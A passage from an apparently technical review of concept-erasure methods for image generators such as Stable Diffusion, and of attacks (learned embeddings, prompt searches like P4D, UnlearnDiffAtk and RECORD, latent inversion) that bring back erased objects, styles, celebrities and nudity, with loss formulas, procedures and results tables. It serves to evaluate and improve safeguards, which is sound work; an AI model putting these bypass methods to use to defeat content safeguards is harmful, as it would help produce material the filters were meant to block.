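loss = average of ‖ε − ε(z, c\*)‖²

Here ε is the noise that the attacker added, z is the noisy latent, and ε(z, c\*) is the erased model's prediction. A prompt that points toward churches helps the model separate a church from the noise, so lowering the loss moves the vector toward whatever the model still associates with churches. The attacker then generates pictures from fresh noise with the prompt "a photo of c\*". The search never uses the judge's score, so the pictures are unlikely to be adversarial examples that only fool the judge.

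Pham and colleagues say they tailored their procedures to each erasure method, but they used standard Textual Inversion for the five methods that edit weights, so those tests were generic optimised attacks. A search designed for ESD, for instance, might have recovered more.

### Changing the attack to cancel the steering

Standard Textual Inversion failed against Negative Prompt, and the formula for the steering explains why. Negative Prompt takes classifier-free guidance and replaces the prediction made without a prompt with the prediction for the unwanted concept c. For a user's prompt p, the program uses

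steered prediction = ε(z, c) + α · [ε(z, p) − ε(z, c)]

Suppose again that the model predicts 2 without a prompt and 5 for "church", so that ordinary guidance at α = 7.5 gives 24.5. Because the weights are unedited, standard inversion finds roughly a synonym for "church", for which the model also predicts about 5. The steered prediction is then 5 + 7.5 × (5 − 5) = 5, the same as if the prompt had been "church".

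Pham and colleagues therefore changed the objective. They looked for a token whose steered prediction matches what ordinary guidance would have produced for the concept:

loss = average of ‖[ε(z) + α(ε(z, c) − ε(z))] − [ε(z, c) + α(ε(z, c\*) − ε(z, c))]‖²

In the example, the prediction for the new token must be 7.6, because 5 + 7.5 × (7.6 − 5) = 24.5. It must exceed the prediction for "church" by enough to cancel the steering. This attack is adaptive because its objective includes the defence's formula. A tester who used only the standard attack would have overestimated Negative Prompt's robustness.

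Safe Latent Diffusion needed another change to the attack because its steering term at each step depends on the terms from earlier steps, and keeping all of them for the gradient calculation takes too much memory. Pham and colleagues approximated the chain with 35 evenly spaced steps. They report that more memory allows a better approximation and a stronger attack, so their results for this method probably understate the attack's success. The attack usually overcame the weak, medium and strong settings. The maximum setting was the hardest to beat, but it could also change a picture's content completely.

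### What came back

For objects, Pham and colleagues generated 500 images for each of ten ImageNet classes and used a classifier to identify the main object in each image. They tested identities in the same way, with Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie as the erased concepts and a celebrity detector in place of the classifier. The table gives the average share of images in which the classifier or detector found the erased concept.

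| Method | Inversion objective | Objects, by name | Objects, learned token | Celebrities, by name | Celebrities, learned token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | – | 77.9% | – | 90.9% | – |
| ESD | Standard | 0.2% | 60.1% | 0.4% | 60.7% |
| Unified Concept Editing | Standard | 2.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 62.3% |
| Selective Amnesia | Standard | 10.6% | 40.3% | 4.8% | 67.1% |
| Forget-Me-Not | Standard | 3.9% | 44.6% | 0.3% | 47.0% |
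| Ablating Concepts | Standard | 0.04% | 45.5% | 1.9% | 76.6% |
| Negative Prompt | Altered | 28.6% | 76.2% | 44.7% | 73.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | Altered | 23.0% | 79.5% | 5.0% | 72.3% |

Across the seven methods, average accuracy for objects rose from 9.89% to 57.94%. For identities, Pham and colleagues report a rise from 8.15% to 67.13%, but the second figure averages only four of the methods, and the average for all seven is 65.6%. The final conference version reports a higher average for objects, 68.8%, because its averages leave out Selective Amnesia, Forget-Me-Not and Ablating Concepts, the three methods on which the attack recovered the fewest objects.

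The averages hide large differences, as the results for churches show. With ESD, the rate rose from 0.8% by name to 87.4% with the learned token. With Selective Amnesia it rose only from 56.2% to 65.6%, because the method had barely suppressed churches to begin with. The 0.8% for ESD is surprising, since the method's inventors had still found churches in 54.2% of images. Pham and colleagues trained their own copy and worded the prompt slightly differently. Their copy suppressed the word "church" far better, but this made no difference to the attack.

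For styles, 50 people gave 96 ratings each, comparing images with an artist's real works on a five-point scale, as in the ESD study. Images from the erased models averaged 1.31 when the prompt named the artist and 3.7 when it used the learned token. The images made with learned tokens also scored higher than those the original model made from the artist's name.

That last comparison isn't quite fair, because the token, unlike the name, had been fitted to example paintings. The same advantage may explain why Safe Latent Diffusion with a learned token produced recognizable garbage trucks 94.8% of the time, compared with 83.2% for the original model prompted by name. It is fairer to compare the erased models with the original model using its own learned token. Pham and colleagues did this with CLIP scores, and the erased models did about as well as the original, both at reproducing a concept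 and at placing it in new scenes.

### Where the attack failed

The attack failed most clearly against Forget-Me-Not. It recovered no churches or English springer spaniels and almost no chain saws (0.2%), although it recovered parachutes in 93.4% of images. Selective Amnesia also resisted the attack on some classes, with recovery rates of 2.0% for chain saws and 8.2% for springers.

Pham and colleagues found that the three Forget-Me-Not models that resisted the attack were also bad at drawing unrelated things. The team may have caused some of that damage, because Forget-Me-Not's released training scripts covered only identities and the team adjusted the training for objects until the erasure seemed to work. The models' resistance to the attack may therefore reflect how these particular copies were trained more than the method itself.

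Even if the model is undamaged, an attack that never succeeds wouldn't show that the concept was gone. The search may have stopped too early or started from a poor point. The concept might also be reachable through another input, as with the erased church that reappeared when Lu and colleagues added noise during denoising. Repeating the attack with more steps and new starting points would test whether the first search was too limited. Running the same attack on the same model for an unrelated object, such as a parachute, would test for general damage. If that attack also failed, the model's problem would extend well beyond churches.

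### Is erasure an input filter?

Pham and colleagues conclude that erasure methods act as input filters, blocking the concept's name but leaving the model able to generate the concept. They base this on three observations: after erasure, the name no longer produces the concept, other embeddings still do, and those embeddings also produce it in the original model.

Most of the weight edits stop prompts that name the concept from producing it, but Negative Prompt still allowed French horns in 62.4% of images, and Safe Latent Diffusion allowed golf balls in 60.2%. Pham and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they call all seven methods effective against such prompts.

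The evidence that other embeddings still work is much stronger, provided that the search finds knowledge already in the model rather than adding it from the example pictures. Pham and colleagues checked this assumption separately.

Their third and most interesting observation is that tokens learned for Van Gogh's style on erased models also worked in the original model. The first version of the paper took this as evidence that erasure was "merely remapping the concept in token space". But if erasure had moved the style elsewhere, there would be little reason to expect a token for the new location to work in the original model. It is more likely that the token already worked before the edit and the edit missed it. The conference version drops the remapping explanation and says only that "some degree of input filtering is occurring", which is a better reading. However, the evidence for transfer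 is a set of pictures for one style, with no success rate.

Even this weaker claim doesn't fit all seven methods. Standard inversion on unedited weights finds something close to a synonym for "church", which would defeat a filter that blocked only that word. Negative Prompt withstood this attack because it pushes every image away from churches, whatever the prompt.

The weight edits may also do more than filter. The attack brought objects back to about the original level for the two steering methods, but only to 40–60% for the methods that edit weights. Golf balls reached 98.8% with Safe Latent Diffusion and 18.6% with Unified Concept Editing. We can't tell from these results whether the edit damaged the model's ability to draw golf balls or the standard search was too weak to find them.

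Later experiments support the narrower claim that many edits work mainly on embeddings close to the concept's name. In *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) searched for Van Gogh embeddings at set distances from his name. After erasure with ESD, embeddings close to the name no longer produced his style, but those further away still did.

They also trained a small model to draw handwritten digits from prompts made of just eight numbers, then fine-tuned it to draw other digits when asked for a zero. With so few numbers, they could test every prompt on a grid of five values per number. Some of these 390,625 prompts still produced a zero with very high probability. An exhaustive search can't get stuck as an optimised attack can, so it gives cleaner evidence, though on a far simpler model.

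In *SuMa*, Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025) measured how far erasure with Ablating Concepts extends to similar tokens. They collected several learned tokens for a concept and erased one. The others, whose cosine similarity to it was between 0.6 and 1, also stopped working. Textual Inversion on the edited model then found new tokens that still produced the concept, with a similarity to the erased token of only 0.3 to 0.4.

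In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) left the prompt and the weights unchanged. They took a signal from the original model's response to the concept and added it to the erased model's internal activations. Cats returned in 74% of images for ESD-x and 76% for Unified Concept Editing, which both edit the cross-attention layers where the text enters, but in only 10% for ESD-u, which edits other layers. Random signals brought back no cats with any of the three methods.

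One would expect that pattern if the cross-attention edits block the concept as it enters the model. But bicycles returned every time for all three methods, and Monet's style never returned for any method tested. The added signal also carries information about the concept, so the model may be generating a cat partly from that information, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

### The methods that came after

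Pham and colleagues had already argued that erasure lowers the probability of drawing the concept only for certain inputs, when it should lower it across all inputs. Nobody can calculate that overall probability, but they suggested that developers could at least train the model against attack inputs.

In their 2024 paper, the group tried an edit that doesn't depend on the concept's name. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to draw the concept with an empty caption, recorded how the weights had changed, and subtracted a multiple of that change from the original weights. With a small multiple, prompting with the concept's name no longer produced the concept, but Concept Inversion still recovered it. A larger multiple blocked the attack but somewhat degraded unrelated images. Lu and colleagues later measured 6.2% recovery under Textual Inversion for this kind of edit, compared with 71.2% for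 Unified Concept Editing. The edited model could still fill in a masked part of *The Starry Night* recognizably, although the visible part of the painting contains many clues to the rest.

Other researchers took up training against attacks. *TINA* (2026), a paper on an attack that uses no text, lists RECE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO as the main robust methods, and Nguyen and colleagues add an earlier one, RACE. Such training did not always protect against Concept Inversion. Nguyen and colleagues show that the attack recovered garbage trucks from both RACE and AdvUnlearn, which had trained against combinations of existing tokens, not newly learned ones.

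STEREO, by Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), includes the attack in its training. It repeatedly searches for inputs that bring the concept back, then erases them all in a single round of fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of learned tokens that STEREO erased. Concept Inversion succeeded 85.32% of the time with two tokens and 3.21% with three. They conclude that erasing enough tokens together eradicates the model's knowledge of the concept, but a low score against the attack used in training is weak evidence for that.

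## Stronger prompt search against the same erased models

Learned embeddings only help someone who can feed vectors into the model. Most image generator users can only enter text prompts, so several groups have built attacks that search for prompts to bring back an erased concept.

Text is harder to search. The vocabulary of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 49,408 tokens, which gives about 120 trillion three-token sequences, with no smooth path from one to the next. A failed search leaves nearly all of them untried. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Beerens, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the search method can matter. When ESD had been used to erase Van Gogh's style, two established attacks, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, brought it back 6.6% and 5.4% of the time, while the paper's own search, RECORD, did so 64.0% of the time.

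### What the older attacks look for

Ring-A-Bell searches for prompts without using the denoiser. It takes pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a church, subtracts one embedding from the other in each pair, and averages the differences to get a vector for "church". It then adds a multiple of that vector to the embedding of another prompt. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates candidate prompts, searches for real tokens whose embedding is close to the sum. The tester needs only a copy of the text encoder, so the attack suits closed services.

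Prompting4Debugging, or P4D, by Chin, Jiang and colleagues, uses two denoisers, the original and the erased one. The attacker gives the original model a prompt c that names the concept and searches for a prompt p that makes the erased model predict the same noise:

loss = average of ‖original ε(z, c) − erased ε(z, p)‖²

In the earlier example, the original model predicted 5 for "church" and the ESD copy predicted −1. P4D looks for other words that make the copy predict 5.

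UnlearnDiffAtk needs the erased model's weights and a picture of the concept, but not the original model. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, built it on the fact that an image generator can also classify images. Add noise to a picture of a church and ask the model to predict that noise, once with the prompt "church" and once with "truck". The prompt that gives the smaller error is the model's label for the picture. If the average errors are a and b, the probability of the first label is

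exp(−a) / [exp(−a) + exp(−b)]

If the errors are 1 for "church" and 4 for "truck", "church" gets a probability of about 95%. Erasure should raise the error for "church". The attack then searches for another prompt that the erased model would rate as the most probable label.

Calculating this probability over many rival prompts would take a lot of computation. But the rival prompts' errors don't depend on p, so the attacker only has to reduce p's error.

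Zhang and colleagues reach this result through an inequality, although the simplification is exact as long as the rival prompts stay fixed. The simplified objective is the same denoising loss that Concept Inversion uses, but UnlearnDiffAtk fits real tokens to one picture, while Concept Inversion fits a free vector to several.

The target picture can come from almost any source. Against ESD, pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 worked about as well as pictures from version 1.4, with a 60% success rate for churches in both cases.

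P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk both use gradients to move token vectors, then replace each vector with a token from the vocabulary. The replacement can undo the progress. Suppose each token's vector were a single number, with tokens at 0, 3 and 10. A search that starts at 0 might find the loss is lowest at 1.2, but the nearest token is still the one at 0. The search would never try the token at 10, even though it might make the model generate the church again.

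### How much the search contributes

Zhang and colleagues tested four objects, using 50 prompts written by GPT-4 for each. They added three optimised tokens to the front of each prompt and left its original text, random seed and guidance setting unchanged. The table gives the share of prompts that produced the object.

| Erased object | ESD, no attack | ESD, P4D | ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk | Forget-Me-Not, no attack | Forget-Me-Not, P4D | Forget-Me-Not, UnlearnDiffAtk |
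|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 14% | 56% | 60% | 52% | 98% | 96% |
| Parachute | 4% | 48% | 54% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Tench (a fish) | 2% | 28% | 36% | 42% | 96% | 100% |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 20% | 24% | 40% | 98% | 98% |

On Forget-Me-Not, UnlearnDiffAtk tied with P4D twice and lost once, although Zhang and colleagues write that it consistently beat P4D. A difference of four percentage points is only two prompts, so the two attacks are roughly equal here. UnlearnDiffAtk has a clearer advantage in speed, taking about 31 minutes per prompt on one GPU compared with 44 for P4D.

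The Forget-Me-Not results also help explain why learned embeddings recovered no churches from this method in Pham and colleagues' study. Zhang and colleagues' copy drew churches for half of the ordinary prompts and nearly all of the attacked ones, so the earlier resistance seems to have come from the particular copy that Pham and colleagues tested.

For Van Gogh's style on ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk raised the rate from 2% to 32%, counting only images for which a 129-class style classifier ranked Van Gogh first. When images with Van Gogh anywhere in the top three were counted, the rate rose from 16% to 76%.

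A success rate alone doesn't show that the optimisation helped, because adding random words might also work. Zhang and colleagues checked this in an appendix, using 142 prompts from I2P and an ESD model with nudity erased. The original prompts succeeded 20.42% of the time. Adding random text, with up to 40 tries, succeeded 57.75% of the time. P4D reached 69.71% and UnlearnDiffAtk 76.05%, using 40 optimisation steps each.

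So random text produced about two-thirds of UnlearnDiffAtk's gain over no attack. The gradients helped, but less than you would infer from the headline number. The result doesn't improve the case for ESD, since an attacker can add random words without seeing the weights. A low UnlearnDiffAtk score is also less reassuring, because a search that only modestly beats random guessing can easily miss prompts that work.

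The team also tried random seeds but scored them differently, averaging the success rate over the seeds for each prompt. This gave 14.01%, lower than no attack. An attacker who can choose the seed would instead keep the best picture. If every prompt had the same 14% chance on each seed, trying 40 seeds would almost always produce a success. If 14% of prompts always worked and the rest never did, the success rate would stay at 14%. The average is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how a seed search compares with the other attacks.

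### Changing one token at a time

RECORD's loss, like P4D's, compares the erased model's noise prediction with the original model's, so the attacker needs both sets of weights. This is a small obstacle when the erased model is an edited copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4. RECORD differs most from P4D in its search, which uses coordinate descent to improve one token of the prompt at a time while holding the others fixed.

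For an erased church, the procedure is as follows:

1. Start with a prompt, treated as a list of tokens, and pick one position in it.
2. Draw a random sample of tokens and use them to estimate how the loss changes with the vector at that position.
3. Search the whole vocabulary for the K tokens that best match the direction of improvement.
4. Put each of these tokens into the prompt, calculate its loss, and pick the best one.
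5. Keep the new token if it improves the prompt, then move to the next position.

The attack uses the gradient only to shortlist real tokens, then chooses among them by their actual loss, so it never has to round a promising vector to a token that may do nothing. In the example with tokens at 0, 3 and 10, the token at 10 may make the shortlist, in which case the attack tests it directly.

Coordinate descent can also miss better prompts. Suppose a prompt has a loss of 10. Replacing its first token raises the loss to 11, replacing its second raises it to 12, and replacing both lowers it to 2. A search that changes one token at a time rejects both single changes and never finds the pair. RECORD's results are therefore also a lower bound on how effective prompt attacks can be.

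Beerens and colleagues ran RECORD alongside the older attacks on several erased models. One was AdvUnlearn, which its developers had trained to withstand prompt attacks. These are the results for Van Gogh's style:

| Erased model | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.6% | 5.4% | 64.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.8% | 2.8% | 33.0% |

The two older attacks agreed on 2.8% for AdvUnlearn, but they search in much the same way and can miss the same prompts. A developer who ran only those two could wrongly conclude that AdvUnlearn had nearly solved the problem. AdvUnlearn was harder to break than ESD under all three attacks, so the older attacks ranked the two models correctly, but they underestimated how often a determined attacker would succeed by a factor of about ten.

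The better search accounts for only part of that factor. UnlearnDiffAtk scored 32% against Van Gogh on ESD in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but 5.4% in those of Beerens and colleagues, who attribute the older attacks' low scores to not holding the random seeds fixed. Zhang and colleagues kept the seed that came with each prompt, so their attack had to succeed with only one pattern of initial noise. A prompt fitted to that pattern may fail on others. The two studies may also differ in their copies of ESD, their prompts and their judges, so the seeds may not explain the whole gap.

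The right way to treat seeds depends on the threat model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can choose any seed and needs only one successful image, so a fixed seed is fair if the no-attack baseline gets the same one. On a hosted service that picks its own seeds, an attacker needs prompts that work on most of them. RECORD's 64.0% is the more worrying figure for such a service, but RECORD needs the erased weights, which the operator would have to keep private.

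The attacks also differ in how much of the prompt they can change. UnlearnDiffAtk keeps the original wording and adds three to five tokens, because Zhang and colleagues wanted "subtle" changes, as in attacks on image classifiers. An attack on a generator doesn't need that restriction, and RECORD can replace the tokens it starts with.

Even RECORD is a generic optimised attack, since it makes no special use of how ESD or AdvUnlearn works.

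### Attacks that score below no attack

In Beerens and colleagues' comparison, some of the older attacks score lower than the no-attack baseline. On a model that Ablating Concepts had edited to remove Van Gogh's style, ordinary prompts produced the style 32.2% of the time, compared with 17.0% for UnlearnDiffAtk.

An attacker can always type the ordinary prompt, so the best available attack succeeds at least 32.2% of the time. The 17.0% therefore shows that the search failed, not that attacking the model makes it safer. This is an especially plain version of the warning signs from image classifiers, because readers can notice it without knowing about gradients, as long as the table includes a no-attack row.

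A search can end up worse than its starting point for several reasons. It lowers a prediction error, while the judge counts pictures that look like Van Gogh's, so a prompt can improve on one measure and get worse on the other. Tokens that help with the noise used in the search may not help with new noise. Added tokens can also weaken the effect of words in the original prompt that were already working.

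Zhang and colleagues' scoring would have hidden the problem. They add the prompts that succeed without an attack to those that succeed only after one, so their attack success rate can't fall below the baseline. This makes sense for measuring the model's weakness, since it takes the better of two inputs for each prompt, but it is a poor measure of the attack because even a useless attack gets credit for every ordinary prompt that succeeds. For Unified Concept Editing, they report that UnlearnDiffAtk produced Van Gogh's style 94% of the time, but ordinary prompts had already done so 62% of the time.

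On Ablating Concepts, they report a rise from 12% to 77%, whereas Beerens and colleagues found a fall. (The 77% must be slightly off, since 50 prompts with one result each can give only even percentages.) The same tool can therefore look powerful or useless against the same erasure method, depending on the seeds, the prompts and how the testers count successes.

Testers should include ordinary prompts in the attack suite and count them when scoring the worst case over attacks. These prompts are legitimate inputs that sometimes beat the optimised ones, and testers can use them to detect when an optimised attack has gone wrong. It would also help if the search kept its starting prompt, compared it with the final one on new seeds, and fell back on it when optimisation had weakened the attack.

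### What a budget of 40 steps hides

UnlearnDiffAtk runs for 40 iterations by default and adds three tokens for styles and objects or five for harmful content. These defaults have become a routine test, and erasure papers from 2026 run such attacks with, for example, 40 iterations and three tokens on 95 prompts.

Shared settings make results easier to compare, and running the attacks is much better than testing only fixed prompts. But treating the score as a property of the model is a mistake, because it also depends on the number of attack steps. Suppose two erased models each produce churches for 5% of prompts after 40 steps. With 400 steps, one might stay at 5% while the other reaches 60%. Papers that stopped at 40 steps would report the same score for both models, even though the first resists this search and the second only slows it down.

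The number of prompts is a separate source of uncertainty. If an attack fails on all 95, the result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%, even if the prompts are a fair sample of those an attacker would use. Testing more prompts would narrow that range but would not make the search stronger.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the default search leaves many options unexplored. When they varied the number of added tokens against ESD, P4D's success rate fell as low as 65.49% at one length and rose to 73.24% at a longer one. Such a drop suggests a problem with the search, and they acknowledge that adding many tokens can make it unstable. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate varied less, between 71.13% and 76.05%, and was highest at the default length of five tokens.

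The position of the added tokens also affected the success rate. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 76.05% of the time with the tokens in front of the prompt and 66.90% with them at the end. P4D did slightly better with its tokens spread through the prompt than with them in front. The default setting uses only one position, but an attacker can try every position and keep whatever works.

Neither study plots success against compute, which would show how much a longer search could still find. Zhang and colleagues report the average time per prompt at a single budget. Beerens and colleagues vary the prompt length and report run times, but the two experiments use different settings, so the results can't be combined into a curve. A useful plot would show the success rate after 40, 80, 160 and more steps, and again with several fresh starts. It would also show the success rate for random text given the same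 number of tries. If the success rate is still rising when the testers stop, the final figure can't be treated as the attack's limit.

The default budget is also small for someone who wants one particular picture. UnlearnDiffAtk takes 31 minutes per object prompt, or about 26 GPU-hours for 50 prompts. An attacker with one GPU could instead spend a day on a single church prompt, which is enough for about 46 complete runs, or more than 1,800 steps.

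## Erasure trained against prompt attacks, tested through other inputs

AdvUnlearn resisted all three prompt searches better than ESD because its developers had trained it against a prompt search. This is adversarial training, the idea behind the classifier whose claimed accuracy Athalye and colleagues could not reduce. How well it works depends on the attack used in training, including which kind of input that attack can change. An image generator also accepts learned embeddings, half-finished pictures and chosen noise, and training against prompt attacks may give little protection against attacks through these inputs.

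### Two forms of adversarial training

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), many of whom had built UnlearnDiffAtk, introduced AdvUnlearn in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. To erase churches, each round of training has an inner search and an outer erasure step:

1. Hold the model fixed and put one extra token in front of the word "church". Adjust that token's vector for 30 steps, so that the model's noise prediction moves toward the original model's prediction for "church". This is P4D's objective.
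2. Hold the new prompt fixed and update the model with ESD's loss, so that it steers away from churches when it receives this prompt.

The outer step also has a term that protects image quality:

loss = ESD loss for the attack prompt + γ · average of ‖new ε(z, r) − original ε(z, r)‖²

Here r is one of 243 harmless prompts, such as "a photo of a [object]". A language model has screened out any that relate to the erased concept. The weight γ is 0.5 for objects and styles. Training runs for 1,000 rounds.

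The team's tests on nudity explain this design. Adding the inner search to ESD cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 73.24% to 43.48%, but it raised FID from 18.18 to 26.48, which means worse images. The quality term brought FID back down to 19.88, but the attack's success rate rose to 64.79%. Both measures improved when the team trained the text encoder instead of the denoiser, with the success rate falling to 21.13% and FID to 19.34.

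The finished encoder also works in related generators. It cut the attack's success rate from 95.74% to 16.20% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 83.10% to 42.96% in Protogen, a less similar model.

STEREO, by Srivatsan and colleagues, edits the denoiser. It uses adversarial training only to collect attack inputs:

1. Erase the concept from a working copy of the denoiser, using a loss similar to ESD's.
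2. Run Textual Inversion on the copy to learn a token that brings the concept back.
3. Erase that token too, and repeat.
4. Discard the copy, return to the original model, and erase all the collected inputs in one round of fine-tuning.

The copy is no use as a finished model because the repeated erasure ruins it. In the nudity experiment, its FID reached 50.32, compared with 14.13 for the original. The final round protects image quality with anchor prompts, which put the concept in a setting, such as "parachute in the sky". Leaving out some rescaling, the denoiser learns to predict

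target = ε(z) + (what the anchor prompt adds) − (what the attack inputs add, on average)

Suppose the original model predicts 2 without a prompt. The anchor prompt adds 4, with 3 coming from the parachute and 1 from the sky. The attack inputs add 3 on average. The target is then 2 + 4 − 3 = 3, which keeps the sky's contribution and drops the parachute's.

This target alone, with no learned tokens, cut the success rate of attacks using learned embeddings on nudity to 46.31%, from 86.31% for ESD. Adding one learned token reduced the rate to 8.42%, and adding two reduced it to 4.21%.

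### The same models under prompts and embeddings

Srivatsan and colleagues compared the methods on 95 prompts from I2P, with nudity as the erased concept and NudeNet as the detector. The learned embeddings come from Pham and colleagues' Concept Inversion attack.

| Model | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | Learned embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 74.73% | 90.27% | 90.52% | 94.73% |
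| ESD | 3.15% | 43.15% | 35.79% | 86.31% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.05% | 3.40% | 0.00% | 66.31% |
| STEREO | 1.05% | 4.21% | 2.10% | 4.21% |

Each prompt accounts for about one percentage point here, so the two robust methods are practically tied under both prompt attacks. A developer who ran only those attacks would have had no reason to prefer STEREO. But AdvUnlearn fails about two-thirds of the time when attacked with learned embeddings.

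AdvUnlearn is bound to fail against an attacker who can feed embeddings straight into the denoiser. It trains only the text encoder, so the denoiser is unchanged and can still draw churches. The attacker can run the word "church" through the original encoder, which is public, and pass the result to the denoiser. This requires no search, and training the encoder for longer wouldn't help because the attack bypasses it. Zhang and colleagues present the trained encoder as something developers can plug into other models, but anyone with the weights can just as easily replace it with the original.

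Concept Inversion has a harder task because its learned token enters before the encoder, so the edited encoder still processes it. The 66.31% result is therefore also evidence about the encoder. Like Concept Inversion, AdvUnlearn's inner search adjusts a token's vector without rounding it to a real word, but it keeps the concept's name in the prompt and stops after 30 steps. Concept Inversion omits the name, learns from pictures and runs far longer.

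Zhang and colleagues had found the same weakness, though their rate for nudity was lower, at 39.44%. Learned embeddings brought back churches 36% of the time, compared with 6% for UnlearnDiffAtk, and garbage trucks 44%, compared with 8%. They call this unsurprising, because Textual Inversion can represent objects that were never in a model's training data. If they are right, the learned token may itself encode the church, and the attack's success is weak evidence of what the model retained.

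STEREO's results are evidence against the strong form of that reply, which holds that a learned embedding can carry a concept into any model. With the tench as the erased concept, learned embeddings succeeded 97.2% of the time on the unedited model, 91.0% on AdvUnlearn and 9.78% on STEREO. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because STEREO had been trained against embeddings of this kind. Srivatsan and colleagues used different pictures for training and testing, but the attack was essentially the same. Their prompt attacks, which weren't used in training, are the fairer test of STEREO.

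*BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) uses no attacks in training and limits how much an edit can change a layer's output outside the range of activations linked to the concept. On the same nudity test, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it 37.89% of the time and learned embeddings 13.68%. BARRIER is much weaker than AdvUnlearn against prompts but much stronger against embeddings. Miksa and colleagues say AdvUnlearn and STEREO reach lower rates because their developers optimised them directly against these attacks. That fits STEREO's result under learned embeddings, but those embeddings succeeded against AdvUnlearn nearly five times as often as against BARRIER.

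### Noise, head starts and missing pieces

The probes that Lu and colleagues used give the model an ordinary prompt and change something else. They tested STEREO but not AdvUnlearn.

Their noise probe adds random noise at seven strengths, without giving the model a picture or an optimised input. On ESD-x, the erased concept returned in 30.7% of cases, compared with 20.4% under an ordinary noisy sampler. For Unified Concept Editing, the rate rose from 16.9% to 21.9%. Choosing the best of several pictures must account for part of these increases. STEREO produced the concept only 1.1% of the time.

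STEREO did worse when the original model ran the first steps of generation. The erased object appeared in 3.2% of images after 5 such steps and 21.2% after 10. Plain gradient ascent provides a rough control. It produced the object from only 3.2% of the same 10-step starts, so the partly generated image alone is not enough to produce a recognizable object. General damage to the model doesn't easily explain the gap, since accuracy on unrelated concepts was 52.2% for gradient ascent and 52.8% for STEREO. STEREO probably retained something that gradient ascent had removed.

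That 52.8% is also a reason to be cautious about image quality scores. Srivatsan and colleagues report an FID of 15.70 for STEREO with nudity erased, close to the original model's 14.13, and conclude that STEREO largely preserves quality. Lu and colleagues found a much larger loss when they tested named objects and styles, and Nguyen and colleagues also found that STEREO's robustness reduces image quality.

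The inpainting probe is harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues hid part of a picture of the concept and had each model fill the gap. The classifier recognized the concept in 77.7% of pictures from the original model and in 61.7% to 69.1% of those from the erased models, including the one damaged by gradient ascent. But the classifier was given the whole picture, and may have recognized the concept mostly from the part that no model had changed. Scoring the same pictures with the gap left grey would show how much that part contributed.

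They also used a CLIP score to measure how well the filled region alone matched the concept's name. The original model scored 29.5, ESD-x 26.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. ESD-x and ESD-u had almost identical results on whole pictures, at 69.1% and 68.5%, so judging whole pictures hid a real difference between them.

### Three kinds of input in one benchmark

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents on the same erased models. The erased concepts were ten everyday classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, and an object detector checked the images for them. One of the three erasure methods, Receler, includes adversarial prompts in its training.

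Latent inversion, which people also use to edit photographs, runs the denoising steps backwards from a picture to the initial noise that would lead to it. The tester inverts a picture of the erased object, then runs the erased model forwards from that noise and checks whether the object comes back.

The table gives the share of pictures in which the detector found the erased object. The prompt was empty for the two rows with inverted latents.

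| Input | ESD | Unified Concept Editing | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Latent inverted on the original model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Latent inverted on the erased model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

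Receler shows the same pattern as AdvUnlearn. Ring-A-Bell has no effect on it, but embeddings learned on the erased model bring the object back more than half the time. An attacker without the erased model's weights succeeds less often, although slightly altering the example images before learning the embedding raised the success rate against ESD from 41.2% to 74.0%.

The near-uniform scores in the last row are a reason to doubt that inverted latents are really the most powerful attack. Inverting a picture on a model and then running the same model forwards ought to return roughly the same picture, whatever it shows. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the inverted latent "inherently preserves concept-related information".

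The attack worked best with an empty prompt and less well when the prompt named the object. An empty prompt makes the two predictions in classifier-free guidance identical, so the prompt doesn't guide the image, and an erasure edit tied to the concept's name has little effect.

This may also explain why latents from the original model worked so much better on Unified Concept Editing (95.2%) than on ESD (57.3%). Unified Concept Editing changes only the layers that process the prompt, so it probably alters prompt-free denoising less. If so, the score measures how closely the erased model resembles the original when there is no prompt, rather than whether it can generate an airplane.

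### Searching for a starting picture or starting noise

Two later attacks optimise picture-like inputs. RECALL searches for an adversarial image prompt, a picture that the user supplies alongside the text, by adjusting the picture's compressed latent. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced IVO (Initial latent Variable Optimization), which adjusts the noise from which generation begins.

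IVO needs the weights of both the original and the erased model. To recover a parachute, the tester takes a reference picture of one, has a multimodal model describe it, and inverts the picture on the original model. That gives a starting latent z₀. The search then adjusts a copy, z, to minimize

loss = ‖erased ε(z, c) − original ε(z, c)‖² + ‖erased ε(z, c) − original ε(z₀)‖²

The first term is P4D's objective, optimised over the latent instead of the prompt. The second term keeps the erased model's prediction close to what the original model predicts from the starting latent with no prompt, which helps the picture stay on topic. The erased model then generates a picture from the optimised latent and the ordinary prompt for a parachute.

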